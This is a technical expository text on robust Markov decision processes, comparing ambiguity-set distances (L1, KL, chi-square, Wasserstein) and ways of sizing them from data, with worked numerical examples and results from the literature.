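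The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p(s′) log(p(s′)/q(s′)). With radius δ, the worst-case mean is

max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ log( Σ q(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) ) − λδ ],

as Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, recall from earlier work. For a finite number of states this is exact at every positive radius, if the expression at λ = 0 means its limit. The adversary multiplies each estimated probability by a factor proportional to exp(−V(s′)/λ), so low-value outcomes gain weight, and a smaller λ tilts the distribution more strongly. With δ = 0.005, the best λ is about 8.4 and the worst case is again 9.52.

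KL and chi-square agree here because both radii are small. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) expands a family of such distances around the estimate, and to a first approximation a KL radius of δ has the same effect as a chi-square radius of 2δ. At larger radii the two can differ, but neither can lower the mean below the worst outcome already seen. Wang and colleagues show that the KL adversary can put all the probability on that outcome once δ reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. In the example this happens at log 5, or about 1.61, and the worst case is 8 at that radius and any larger one.

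The radii of 0.1 for L1, 0.01 for chi-square and 0.005 for KL are comparable, because every distribution in the chi-square set or the KL set also lies in the L1 set. Yet the L1 set lowers the mean by 0.5, while the other two lower it by only 0.08. Nearly all of this difference comes from the unseen state.

In the act-or-idle problem, this difference can change the planner's decision. Suppose the planner has never seen acting lead to the trap, so the nominal risk is 0. A KL or chi-square set around this estimate excludes unobserved outcomes whatever its radius, so it contains only e = 0. The worst-case return of acting stays at 20, and the planner acts even if the true risk is high. An L1 set allows any e up to ψ/2, so the planner idles once ψ exceeds about 0.105.

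### A test for unseen outcomes

KL, chi-square and total variation are all φ-divergences, which have the form Σ q(s′) φ(p(s′)/q(s′)) for a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. If q(s′) is zero, the term for s′ is usually defined as p(s′) times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. If that limit is infinite, every distribution in the set gives unseen outcomes zero probability. If it is finite, distributions in the set can give them positive probability. The limit is infinite for KL and the chi-square distance above, so they work only between distributions on the same outcomes. Ou and Bi describe φ-divergences in general this way, but the restriction does not apply to total variation or the Hellinger distance, which their own table includes.

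Swapping p and q can change the answer. Reverse KL, the sum of q(s′) log(q(s′)/p(s′)), is also called Burg entropy, and it allows unseen outcomes. With a radius of 2, the worst case in the example is 8 under KL but only 1.3 under Burg entropy. The chi-square distance also has a reversed version, with p in the denominator. At a radius of 0.01, its worst case puts about 0.8 per cent of the probability on the unseen state and gives 9.49 instead of 9.52. A planner who adopts a "KL" or "chi-square" set from a paper or software library should therefore check the order of p and q in the formula.

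The direction also determines whether the adversary can make a seen outcome impossible, which Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) call suppressing in an earlier review also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Under KL, the adversary can remove outcomes but not add them, whereas under Burg entropy it can only add them. Neither divergence takes account of what an outcome is like. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) object in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that the amount of probability the adversary can shift to an unseen outcome under Burg entropy depends on the radius and not on how extreme the outcome is.

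### Moving outcomes to nearby states

The Wasserstein distance takes the similarity of states into account. The planner specifies a distance d(s,s′) between states, and the Wasserstein distance from q to p is the smallest total of probability times distance moved that turns one into the other. With radius θ, the worst-case mean is

max over λ ≥ 0 of [ Σ q(s) × min over s′ of ( V(s′) + λ d(s,s′) ) − λθ ].

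Here λ is the penalty for moving one unit of probability by one unit of distance, and the adversary moves each piece of probability only if the fall in value is at least as large as the penalty. Gao and Kleywegt prove this formula for any nominal distribution under a mild continuity condition on V, which holds whenever the number of states is finite.

A simpler expression shows how the penalty depends on the slope of the value function:

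worst-case mean ≥ mean − θ × (steepest fall in value per unit of distance).

The two sides are equal if the adversary can use the whole radius θ to move probability down the steepest slope. This requires the state at the top of that slope to have an estimated probability of at least θ divided by the slope's length.

Suppose the states in the example lie on a line, with the state worth 10 at position 0 and the state worth 8 at position 1. If the state worth 0 is at position 2, the value falls fastest between positions 1 and 2, by 8 per unit of distance, and a radius of 0.05 lowers the worst-case expected value from 9.6 to 9.2. If the state worth 0 is at position 21 instead, the value falls fastest between the first two states, by 2 per unit, and the same radius gives 9.5. In this second case, the adversary moves no probability to the distant state until it has moved all of it to the state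 worth 8.

| Set | Radius | Worst-case mean | Limit as the radius grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0 |
| L1, seen states only | 0.1 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Chi-square | 0.01 | 9.52 | 8 |
| KL | 0.005 | 9.52 | 8 |
| Burg entropy | 0.005 | 9.52 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, bad state near | 0.05 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, bad state far away | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0 |

Wasserstein sets also make the adversary's choice easy to inspect. Gao and Kleywegt show that when the nominal distribution consists of N equally weighted observations and a worst case exists, there is a worst case that moves each observation to a single new place, except for at most one, which is split between two places. The planner can look at these moves and judge whether errors of that kind are believable.

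### Shaping the set around the values

None of these distances depends on the rewards. Russel and colleagues argue that the set's shape should depend on the values of the next states, because errors in some probabilities lower the return much more than errors in others. They look for the shape that gives the highest guaranteed return at a given level of confidence.

One choice is between L1, which limits the total error across the probabilities, and L∞, which limits the error in each probability separately. An L∞ radius of ψ lowers the mean value of the next state by at most ψ times the sum of the values' distances from their median. Suppose there are five next states, each with an estimated probability of 0.2, and standard sampling bounds give each set 95 per cent coverage from 100 observations. The L1 radius is then about 0.36 and the L∞ radius about 0.16. If the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and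 5, the L1 set lowers the mean by 0.72 and the L∞ set by 0.98. If the values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −5, the L1 set lowers it by 0.90 and the L∞ set by 0.81. This fits Russel and colleagues' advice to prefer L∞ when the value function is sparse, with only a few states standing out.

Their main proposal is a weighted L1 distance, Σ w(s′)|p(s′) − q(s′)|. The larger a state's weight, the faster errors in its probability use up the radius. Maximising the lower bound, with the sum of the squared weights fixed at 1, gives weights proportional to |V(s′) − c|, where c is a central value such as the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. The set therefore allows the least error in the probabilities where errors matter most. With values from 1 to 5, the two extreme states get twice the weight of their neighbours and the middle state gets almost none. For a weighted L∞ distance, the weights are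 proportional to the cube root of |V(s′) − c|.

The planner has to recalculate the radius for the weighted distance to keep the same coverage. The method is also somewhat circular, because the weights depend on the robust values, which depend on the set, so Russel and colleagues start from a rough estimate of the values. Their sampling bounds assume the weights are fixed in advance, so the bounds don't strictly apply when a planner derives the weights from the same records.

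They compared weighted and unweighted sets on four problems: swimming upstream to a reward (RiverSwim), controlling a species' growing population, managing an inventory and balancing a pole on a cart. The table gives the guaranteed returns at 95 per cent confidence for L1 sets whose radii come from either a Bayesian posterior or Hoeffding's concentration inequality.

| Problem | Bayesian, unweighted | Bayesian, weighted | Hoeffding, unweighted | Hoeffding, weighted |
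|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 2,278 | 21,591 | 490 | 655 |
| Population | −107,348 | −7,552 | −110,656 | −89,607 |
| Inventory | 295 | 419 | 184 | 233 |
| Cart-pole | 23.9 | 26.4 | 3.5 | 24.7 |

The gains range from about 11 per cent to a factor of nine in the Bayesian columns where returns are positive. Weighting did not always help. In RiverSwim, weighted and unweighted sets both guaranteed exactly 490 when the radii came from Bernstein's inequality at 95 per cent confidence, although Russel and colleagues write that weighted sets dominated there. They also tightened the weighted L1 sampling bound by a factor of two to match the unweighted one, which helps the weighted Hoeffding sets. All these figures are lower bounds on the return, so they are evidence that weighting tightens the guarantee, but they don't measure how much higher the resulting policies' returns would be under the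 true model.

### How the distance affects the need for data

Shi and colleagues asked whether robust policies take more data to learn than ordinary ones. A simulator draws the same number of transitions from the nominal model for every state and action. The planner estimates the nominal model from these samples and solves the robust problem with a set of fixed radius around the estimate. They count the samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, an ordinary Markov decision process requires SA/[(1 − γ)³ε²] samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

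With total variation of radius σ, the requirement is

SA / [(1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ} ε²],

and Shi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. This is never more than in the ordinary problem. For γ = 0.95 and σ = 0.2 it is about a quarter as much. The adversary can send the process to the worst state with probability σ at every step, so the advantage of being in a good state doesn't last long. The robust values of any two states therefore differ by at most 1/(γ max{1 − γ, σ}), which is 5.3 here, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 20. With less at stake in the next state, estimation errors do less harm.

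Chi-square sets can require many more samples. At a radius of about 1, the number is SA/[(1 − γ)⁴ε²], or 20 times the ordinary amount when γ = 0.95, and for very large radii it grows in proportion to the radius. This may be because chi-square sets magnify errors in the estimated probabilities of rare outcomes. At a radius of 1, the adversary can raise the probability of a bad outcome from 0.01 to about 0.11, and a small error in the estimate of 0.01 has about six times its usual effect on the result.

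For KL sets, Wang and colleagues find that the sample requirement equals that of an ordinary MDP when the radius is below both p_min and (1 − γ)². At radii from 1 up to log(1/p_min), the planner needs at least about e^δ SA/[(1 − γ)⁴ε²] samples. Above log(1/p_min), the requirement drops to SA/p_min and no longer depends on ε, because the samples only have to include every possible next state once. For radii between p_min and 1 − γ, the best upper and lower bounds can still differ by a factor of √δ/p_min. When the objective is the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes the optimal requirement for total variation sets and leaves other distances open.

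A low sample requirement in these results isn't a reason to prefer a distance, because each result measures only how close the planner comes to the best worst-case return for its own set. This can be easy if the worst case doesn't depend on the data. With a total variation radius of 1, for example, the adversary can choose any distribution, so the planner needs no samples.

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) derives how much data it takes to bring the robust policy within a given margin of the true optimum, using Wasserstein sets whose radius shrinks as data accumulate. The probability that the set misses the true distribution falls as exp(−c₂Nθᵐ), where N is the number of samples, θ is the radius, and c₂ and m are constants. Halving the radius therefore takes 2ᵐ times as many samples to keep that probability the same. In the usual bounds of this kind, m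 is the dimension of the random quantity when that dimension exceeds two, so Wasserstein sets can need a lot of data if the planner has to estimate the joint distribution of many quantities.

### Matching the distance to the error

Chi-square and KL sets suit sampling error in the frequencies of known outcomes. With 100 observations, the standard error is 0.05 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a probability of 0.01. A chi-square radius of 0.01 allows errors up to these sizes if the adversary changes one probability and adjusts the others in proportion. An L1 radius of 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.05 in both cases, which is five standard errors for the rare outcome. But to use chi-square or KL sets, the planner must know every possible outcome. An outcome with a true probability of 0.01 fails to appear in 100 observations about 37 per cent of the time, and both sets then exclude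 it.

Total variation suits occasional faults with unknown consequences. If a planner believes that a robot carries out commands as modelled at least 95 per cent of the time, and knows nothing about what happens otherwise, the corresponding total variation radius is 0.05. The set is too pessimistic if the faults can't reach the worst state in the model.

The Wasserstein distance is the better choice when measurements are slightly off. Gao and Kleywegt give the example of a camera that loses contrast, so that the histogram of grey levels in its image is a squeezed version of the true one. The KL divergence from the observed histogram is 5.05 for the true image but only 2.33 for an image too dark to make out, so any KL set large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so the true image is closer.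 Similarly, if a robot's position sensor is off by one cell and the planner records every arrival in cell 6 as an arrival in cell 5, the KL divergence is infinite and the L1 distance is 2, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is one cell.

This advantage depends on a meaningful distance between states. Positions, stock levels and temperatures have one, but medical diagnoses and machine failure modes often don't. If the planner invents a distance for them, the slope of the value function, and therefore the size of the penalty, depends on that choice.

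## Setting the size from data

After choosing a distance, the planner usually makes the radius large enough to cover the sampling error in the record of past transitions at some confidence level, such as 95 per cent.

The confidence level can refer to either coverage or a safe return estimate. Coverage is the probability that the ambiguity set contains the true model. A safe return estimate is a lower bound on a policy's true return that holds with a stated probability. A set with 95 per cent coverage always gives a safe return estimate at 95 per cent, but a much smaller set can give an equally safe estimate. Planners who insist on coverage therefore get over-cautious policies.

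### A radius for any distribution

The loosest construction assumes nothing about the transition probabilities. Petrik and Russel state it in *Beyond Confidence Regions* as an L1 radius for each state and action:

ψ = √[ (2/n) log(SA·2^S/δ) ],

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, n the number of recorded transitions from that state and action, and δ the allowed probability of error.

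The L1 distance between the estimated and the true distribution is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for a single group is too high by more than ψ/2 with probability at most exp(−nψ²/2). There are fewer than 2^S groups, so adding up their error probabilities (a union bound) shows that the chance of such an error in any group is at most 2^S exp(−nψ²/2). The sets for all SA pairs of state and action must contain the true distributions at once, so each pair is allowed an error probability of δ/(SA). Setting 2^S exp(−nψ²/2) equal to δ/(SA) and solving for ψ gives the formula.

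With 20 states, 2 actions and 95 per cent confidence, the logarithm is log(800) + 20 log 2, or about 20.5. A radius of 0.1 requires about 4,110 samples for each state-action pair, or 164,000 in total. The number of states accounts for most of this. With 40 states, each pair needs about 7,020 samples and the total rises to 562,000. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect, since cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 with 20 states adds only 11 per cent to the total.

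The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution. Suppose an action leads to only two of the 20 states, with equal probability. With 4,110 samples, the L1 error stays below about 0.05, half of what the formula allows, at the same confidence level. A planner who knows which states an action can reach may count only those in the 2^S term. In their experiments, Petrik and Russel treat every transition missing from the data as impossible, so their sets exclude unseen dangers, as KL and chi-square sets do.

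The radius can also be smaller when the order of the states' values is known, as in some inventory problems where the value never falls as stock rises. The adversary then always moves probability from better states to worse ones, so the only groups that matter are the k best states for each k. There are about S of these instead of 2^S. The radius becomes √[(2/n) log(S²A/δ)], and the number of samples required in the example drops from 4,110 to about 1,940.

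### Drawing models from a posterior

A Bayesian planner starts with a prior distribution over transition models and updates it with the data. The result, the posterior, describes which models remain plausible and how plausible each one is. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, give a simple procedure for turning it into a radius for each state and action:

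1. Draw many next-state distributions from the posterior.
2. Average them to get the nominal distribution.
3. Compute the distance of each draw from this average.
4. Sort the distances, and take as the radius the smallest one that at least a fraction 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws do not exceed.

The result is a Bayesian credible region. The same steps work for any distance, so the planner doesn't need a new inequality for each one. The posterior can also use data from one state to inform estimates for another. If a population has the same growth rate at every size, data on small populations also narrow the sets for large ones. Behzadian and colleagues point out that models that share data in this way can be useful even with far fewer observations than states.

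The quantile in the last step lies far out in the tail, so the number of draws matters. With 20 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, only one draw in 800 should lie outside the set. Petrik and Russel use 1,000 draws per state-action pair, so at this level the one or two most extreme draws determine the radius. With 200 states and 2 actions, it would take 8,000 draws to get even one outside the set on average.

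The Bayesian guarantee also has a different meaning. With the concentration bound, whatever the true model is, at least 95 per cent of the datasets it could produce lead to a set that contains it. The credible region contains the true model with 95 per cent probability given the planner's dataset, but only if the prior is right.

A three-state example from *Beyond Confidence Regions* illustrates the difference. An action leads to the three states with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and in ten trials it led to them 3, 2 and 5 times. The planner wants 90 per cent confidence. Suppose reaching the third state gives a reward of 1 and the other two give 0, so the true expected reward is 0.5.

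The concentration radius is √(0.2 × log 240), or about 1.05. The adversary can therefore remove up to 0.52 from the third state's probability, which is more than its estimated value of 0.5, so the lower bound on the payoff is 0. In the Bayesian version, a uniform prior in effect adds one observation to each count. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors, with parameters 4, 3 and 6. The third state's nominal probability is 6/13, or about 0.46. The radius is about 0.62, and the lower bound rises to 0.15.

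### Why coverage is more than safety requires

The credible region is still larger than it needs to be. In the three-state example, it allows for the data to overstate or understate the probability of each state. But the payoff falls short of the estimate only if the data overstate the probability of the third state, so a planner who cares about this payoff needs only a lower bound on that probability, not a region around the whole distribution.

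Petrik and Russel give two reasons why coverage is a stricter requirement than necessary. First, if the set contains the true distribution p*, then the worst expected value over the set is at most p*·v for every value function v at once, even one chosen after learning p* to exploit the planner's error. But the planner computes v from the data, so in the Bayesian setting v is already fixed when we ask how likely the various models are. The inequality therefore only has to hold with high probability for each v separately.

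The second reason is that coverage gives valid lower bounds for all policies at once. The planner will carry out only one policy, and a safe estimate of that policy's return requires the inequality to hold only for its robust value function.

In the example, the planner can use a low quantile of the posterior distribution of the third state's probability. There are three state-action pairs, so each gets an error allowance of 0.1/3, or about 0.033. The corresponding quantile is about 0.22.

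| Construction | L1 radius | Lower bound on the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration bound | 1.05 | 0 |
| Bayesian credible region | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Posterior quantile of the payoff | none needed | 0.22 |

The concentration bound would reach 0.22 only after about 36 observations in the same proportions. But part of the advantage comes from the uniform prior, so someone who distrusts that prior has less reason to trust the 0.22.

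The argument also depends on the Bayesian reading of probability. Suppose a planner computes separate classical bounds for ten actions, each with a 5 per cent chance of being too high, and picks the action with the highest bound. If the errors are independent, at least one bound is too high about 40 per cent of the time, and the planner is especially likely to pick an action whose bound is too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The classical planner therefore has to correct for having picked the highest of ten bounds. A Bayesian with the right prior needs no correction, because each bound holds with 95 per cent probability given the data, and the choice among them depends only on the data.

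### RSVF: fitting the set to the value function

In a full problem the planner can't simply read off a quantile, because the values and the ambiguity set depend on each other, as they do with weighted sets. Petrik and Russel's algorithm, robustification with sensible value functions (RSVF), deals with this loop by trial and error:

1. Start with a guess of the value function. An earlier version, in Russel and Petrik (2018), *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, takes the optimal values under the average posterior model.
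2. Put this value function on a list.
3. For each state and action and each v on the list, draw distributions p from the posterior, compute p·v for each draw, and find the level g that a fraction 1 − δ/(SA) of the results reach or exceed. Any distribution with p·v ≤ g is pessimistic enough for that v.
4. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 ball that contains at least one sufficiently pessimistic distribution for every v on the list. The centre of the ball is free to move, and a linear program finds both centre and radius.
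5. Solve the robust problem with these sets, which gives a new policy and a new value function.
6. Check whether every set also contains a distribution that is pessimistic enough for the new value function. If so, stop. Otherwise, add the new function to the list and go back to step 3.

When the algorithm stops, the worst-case return of its policy is a safe return estimate. If it does not stop by itself, the planner can switch to credible regions for the states and actions that still fail the check.

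With only one value function on the list, the smallest ball has a radius of zero. In the three-state example, the set could be the single distribution (0.43, 0.35, 0.22). This set contains the true model with probability zero, but its bound on the payoff holds with a probability of about 97 per cent. The planner gets this bound by centring the set on a pessimistic distribution instead of widening it around the best estimate.

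Petrik and Russel first test RSVF on a single state and action with five possible next states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They simulate 200 datasets of each size and count how often the lower bound exceeds the true value. At 95 per cent confidence, this should happen at most 5 per cent of the time. It happens 0 per cent of the time for the concentration bounds and the credible regions, so both are more cautious than the planner asked for. For RSVF it happens 5 per cent of the time, as intended. However, they draw the true probabilities from the same prior that RSVF uses, so the result doesn't show how RSVF performs with a wrong prior.

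They then compare the methods on two full decision problems. In RiverSwim, with 100 repetitions and an uninformative prior, credible regions improve only slightly on the concentration bound, while RSVF's estimates are much closer to the best possible return. In a model of a growing population, where the prior contains the growth equation, credible regions do better and RSVF does better still. Russel and Petrik report an almost twofold gain over credible regions in their version of this problem. Like the figures for weighted sets, these comparisons are of the lower bound, not the policy's actual return.

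In both problems the violation rate is 0 per cent for every robust method, including RSVF. Russel and Petrik attribute this to the union bound across states, the approximate construction of the sets and rectangularity.

The ten-stage task from earlier shows how strongly combining many states can affect the bound. Suppose each stage has an estimated success rate of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.02, and the errors are independent. To be 95 per cent sure that all ten lower bounds hold, the planner allows each bound a 0.5 per cent chance of failing and so assumes a success rate of about 0.85 at every stage. The bound on completing the task is then about 0.19. But independent errors partly cancel, so the chance of completing the task is above 0.31 with 95 per cent probability. It would fall below 0.19 only if the estimate were off by more than eight standard deviations, which an experimenter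 would never see. Choosing a better set for each state separately can't remove this kind of caution.

### The percentile criterion

If a safe return estimate is what the planner wants, it can make this the objective from the start. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, propose choosing the policy π and the number y together:

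maximise y subject to: the probability that R(π,P) ≥ y is at least 1 − δ,

where P follows the posterior. With δ = 0.05, the planner picks the policy with the highest 5th percentile of expected return across the plausible models. Finance calls such a percentile the value at risk. At δ = 0.5 the planner maximises the median return, and as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out, demanding full confidence turns the problem back into robust optimisation.

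Suppose the act-or-idle planner, who is certain that the risk e is at most 0.06, gives exactly 90 per cent probability to a risk of at most 0.01. With δ = 0.1, acting guarantees 16.8 and idling guarantees 10, so the planner acts. With δ = 0.05, the planner may have to allow for a risk as high as 0.06. Acting may then guarantee as little as 9.3, in which case the planner idles.

The criterion ignores how low the return is in the cases it leaves out. If the remaining 10 per cent of probability lay on e = 0.5, where acting is worth only 1.9, the planner with δ = 0.1 would still act and report a guarantee of 16.8. The choice of δ therefore needs as much justification as the choice of a radius, although δ at least has a plain meaning, as the chance the planner accepts of a return below the guarantee.

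Delage and Mannor show that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently, for example when only the rewards are uncertain and follow a normal distribution. The problem is NP-hard with general uncertainty about transitions. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they also give an approximate objective for this case, with an error proportional to 1/√(δN), where N is the number of transitions observed from the least-observed state-action pair, so one rarely tried action can weaken the guarantee for the whole problem. The approximate objective is non-convex, but the survey reports useful results from global search methods.

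Exact methods use mixed-integer programs, in which yes-or-no variables represent the policy and continuous variables represent the values under each model. Steimle et al. (2021) note in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that researchers had managed to solve only small problems this way.

Robust Markov decision processes are a tractable substitute. If the ambiguity set has coverage of at least 1 − δ, its maximin return is a lower bound on the best attainable y. Behzadian and colleagues prove that the gap between the two is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the set's largest span, which is the greatest difference in expected value between two distributions in the set for the same state and action. At γ = 0.95, even a span of 0.05 permits a gap of 1, so the bound is loose. It is useful as a guide to shaping the set, which should be narrow in the direction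 of the value function, whatever its width in other directions.

Using weighted sets like those described earlier reduced the shortfall of the guarantee from the nominal optimum. Across five test problems, the shortfall fell by an average factor of 2.8 with Bayesian sets and 1.6 with sets from concentration bounds. The second average comes almost entirely from a large gain in machine replacement and a smaller one in RiverSwim. In the other three problems, weighting the L1 distance reduced the shortfall by 6 per cent or less. Some guarantees remained very low even with Bayesian sets. In the inventory problem, the best weighted set guaranteed only 13 per cent of the nominal return.

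### Taking the quantile at every state

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without an explicit ambiguity set. They replace the inner minimum of the robust Bellman equation with a quantile:

v(s) = max over a of the α-quantile of [ r(s,a) + γ p·v ],

where p follows the posterior for that state and action. The planner draws a collection of models once and starts with v = 0. In each round, it computes the right-hand side for every draw, takes the α-quantile for each action and keeps the best action. The rounds converge as in ordinary planning. With α = δ/S, the solution is a safe return estimate at level 1 − δ for every starting state. The allowance is δ/S and not δ/(SA) because a deterministic policy uses only one action in each state, so for a Bayesian the other actions can't cause an error.

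Lobo and colleagues illustrate the gain with an action whose three outcomes pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, and the planner wants 80 per cent confidence. Most of the uncertainty is about the split between the first two outcomes, which doesn't matter because they pay the same. But an L1 credible region needs a radius of 0.277 to cover it, and the adversary can use that radius to make the bad outcome more likely. The region therefore guarantees a return of only 0.025. Lobo and colleagues give the quantile as 0.17. An exact calculation gives 0.15, so their figure probably contains some sampling error, but 0.15 is still far above the region's guarantee.

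The method still corresponds to a robust problem. Its ambiguity set for each pair contains every distribution under which the expected value is at least the quantile. In the three-state example, the set contains every distribution that gives the third state a probability of at least 0.22. Its coverage is about 97 per cent, while the single distribution that RSVF might use has a coverage of zero, yet both lead to the same bound. How cautious a set is depends on the lowest expected value it allows, which neither its coverage nor its volume determines.

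With many observations, the two aims differ in the radius they require. The posterior for the expected next-state value is then close to normal, and its 5 per cent quantile lies 1.645 × √(variance/n) below the mean, where the variance is that of the next state's value. A chi-square set with a radius of 1.645²/n, or about 2.7/n, lowers the expected value by the same amount. But 95 per cent coverage with 20 possible next states requires a chi-square radius of about 30.1/n, which lowers the expected value 3.3 times as much. This factor is 1.5 for three next states and 6.7 for a hundred, and it grows roughly with the square root of their number. Lobo and colleagues prove that every credible region must exceed the set implied by their method by at least this factor in some direction.

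The experiments use transition models drawn from a posterior, some to compute policies and others to test them. The table shows the 5th percentile of the expected return over the test models, where higher is better. The two versions of the population problem differ in the number of posterior samples.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at every state | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
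| L1 credible region | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Weighted L1 credible region | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Concentration bound | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

These figures describe what the policies would earn, whereas the comparisons above were of lower bounds. The concentration bound's return of 0 in the inventory problem is what a planner would get by never ordering anything. The quantile method clearly outperforms credible regions in the population problems. In RiverSwim, however, the differences are small and well within the margin of error of about 5, and in the inventory problem a carefully weighted credible region does almost as well.

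A method that maximises the mean return over the models did slightly better in the inventory problem, with 461. It also beat the quantile method in RiverSwim and the larger population problem at δ = 0.3, though it offers no probabilistic guarantee. The test models come from the same posterior as the training models, so this experiment, too, does not test what happens when the prior is wrong. The quantile method also treats errors in different states as unrelated and requires all S quantiles to hold at once, so it would still give a bound of about 0.19 in the ten-stage task.

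### How many safe trials before acting

The act-or-idle problem has one unknown, the risk e, and a higher e always makes acting worse. The region and the return quantile therefore both reduce to an upper limit on e, and the planner still has to choose the statistical bound that sets it. Suppose no recorded trial of acting has led to the trap. The planner wants 95 per cent confidence and divides its error allowance of 0.05 equally among the four state-action pairs, which leaves 0.0125 for acting.

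An exact binomial bound excludes any risk e that would make n trials without a failure too unlikely. The chance of such a record is (1 − e)^n, and the upper limit on e is the value at which this chance equals 0.0125. The L1 bound instead gives an upper limit of ψ/2, with ψ from the formula for S = 2 and A = 2. Acting becomes acceptable when the limit drops below the risk threshold, which is 0.0526 at γ = 0.95 and 0.0101 at γ = 0.99.

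| Bound | Trials needed, γ = 0.95 | Trials needed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 82 | 432 |
| L1 concentration | about 1,040 | about 28,300 |

With the same data and error allowance, the L1 bound keeps the planner idle about 13 times as long as the exact bound in one case and 65 times as long in the other. The L1 bound allows for the sampling error of an event with a probability near one half, which shrinks only as 1/√n. The exact bound on a rare risk shrinks as 1/n when the event has not occurred in n trials. If the threshold is five times smaller, the exact bound therefore requires about five times as many trials and the L1 bound about 27 times as many. A planner who looks far ahead and uses a general-purpose bound can stay idle for purely statistical reasons.

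Other refinements matter much less. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on e needs 81 trials instead of 82, because the prior counts as one extra success. If the planner knows that only acting has an uncertain outcome, it can use the whole allowance of 0.05 on that action, which reduces the requirement to 56 trials at γ = 0.95 and 296 at γ = 0.99. One recorded failure raises the exact requirement at γ = 0.95 from 82 trials to 119.

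The exact bound also separates good risks from bad ones fairly well at the shorter horizon. A run of 82 trials without a failure happens only 0.1 per cent of the time if the true risk is 0.08, where idling is right, and 66 per cent of the time if it is 0.005. At γ = 0.99, acting is still the better choice at a risk of 0.005, but 432 trials without a failure happen only 11 per cent of the time. Most planners in this position would have to keep collecting data after their first failure. With the L1 bound and an observed failure rate of 0.005, they would need about 111,000 trials.

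An idling planner makes no trials of its own, so the trials have to come from earlier operators, a deliberate test or a similar system. Each failed trial leaves a process stuck in the trap.

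## Allowing for disasters the data have never shown

After 82 trials of acting without a failure, the planner in the act-or-idle problem can put an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the risk. If nobody has tried acting, the data give no upper limit. Neither record contains a disaster, so a planner who only counts observed disasters would treat the two cases alike.

*Beyond Confidence Regions* gives the L1 radius of a set that assumes nothing about the transition probabilities. This radius grows without limit as the number of trials falls to zero. No two distributions are more than 2 apart in L1 distance, so a set with a radius of 2 or more contains every distribution and rules nothing out. With 20 states, 2 actions and 95 per cent confidence, the set for an action contains every distribution until the eleventh trial.

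For an action with a vacuous set, the robust Bellman equation gives the value

r(s,a) + γ × (lowest value of any state).

The maximin planner therefore values an untried action as if it were certain to lead to the worst state in the model. In the act-or-idle problem at γ = 0.95, acting is then worth 1 and idling 10. The planner would try acting only if a single step of it gave a reward above 10, twenty times the reward for one step of idling.

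### Avoidance that sustains itself

A planner that idles collects data only about idling, so when it recomputes the ambiguity sets, the set for acting is as large as before and it idles again. If the true risk is 0.005, it loses 8.3 in expected return on each run, or 8,300 over 1,000 runs. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of runs is called linear regret, and it means that the planner never corrects its mistake.

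Planners that explore often use the same kind of set optimistically. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) notes that the UCRL exploration algorithms look for the policy with the highest return under the best model in the set. In the act-or-idle problem, an optimistic planner that has never tried acting assumes that acting has no risk and is worth 20, so it acts. This approach works well if mistakes are temporary, because a bad result shrinks the set and the planner moves on. But in the act-or-idle problem the first bad result is permanent, so the planner can't use what it learned.

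Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, propose moving from caution to optimism during the run. Their planner values each action at the α-quantile of its posterior return. It starts with a low α and raises it as data accumulate, especially for actions it has rarely tried. With a uniform prior on the risk and no trials, the act-or-idle planner would start acting only once α exceeded about 0.947, near the top of its range.

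Song and colleagues prove that their algorithm's Bayesian regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step tends to zero. Bayesian regret is an average over models drawn from the prior, so it can be low even if the loss is large in the world the planner actually faces.

Sometimes exploration can't provide the data a planner needs. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, study a learner that practises in a training environment and needs a policy that is robust to different conditions later. With a total variation set, the adversary can send the process to states that never occur in training. Two problems may then look identical in training and differ only in which action is right in such a state. Lu and colleagues prove that for some problems any learner's regret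 is at least of order ρHK, where ρ is the radius, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes.

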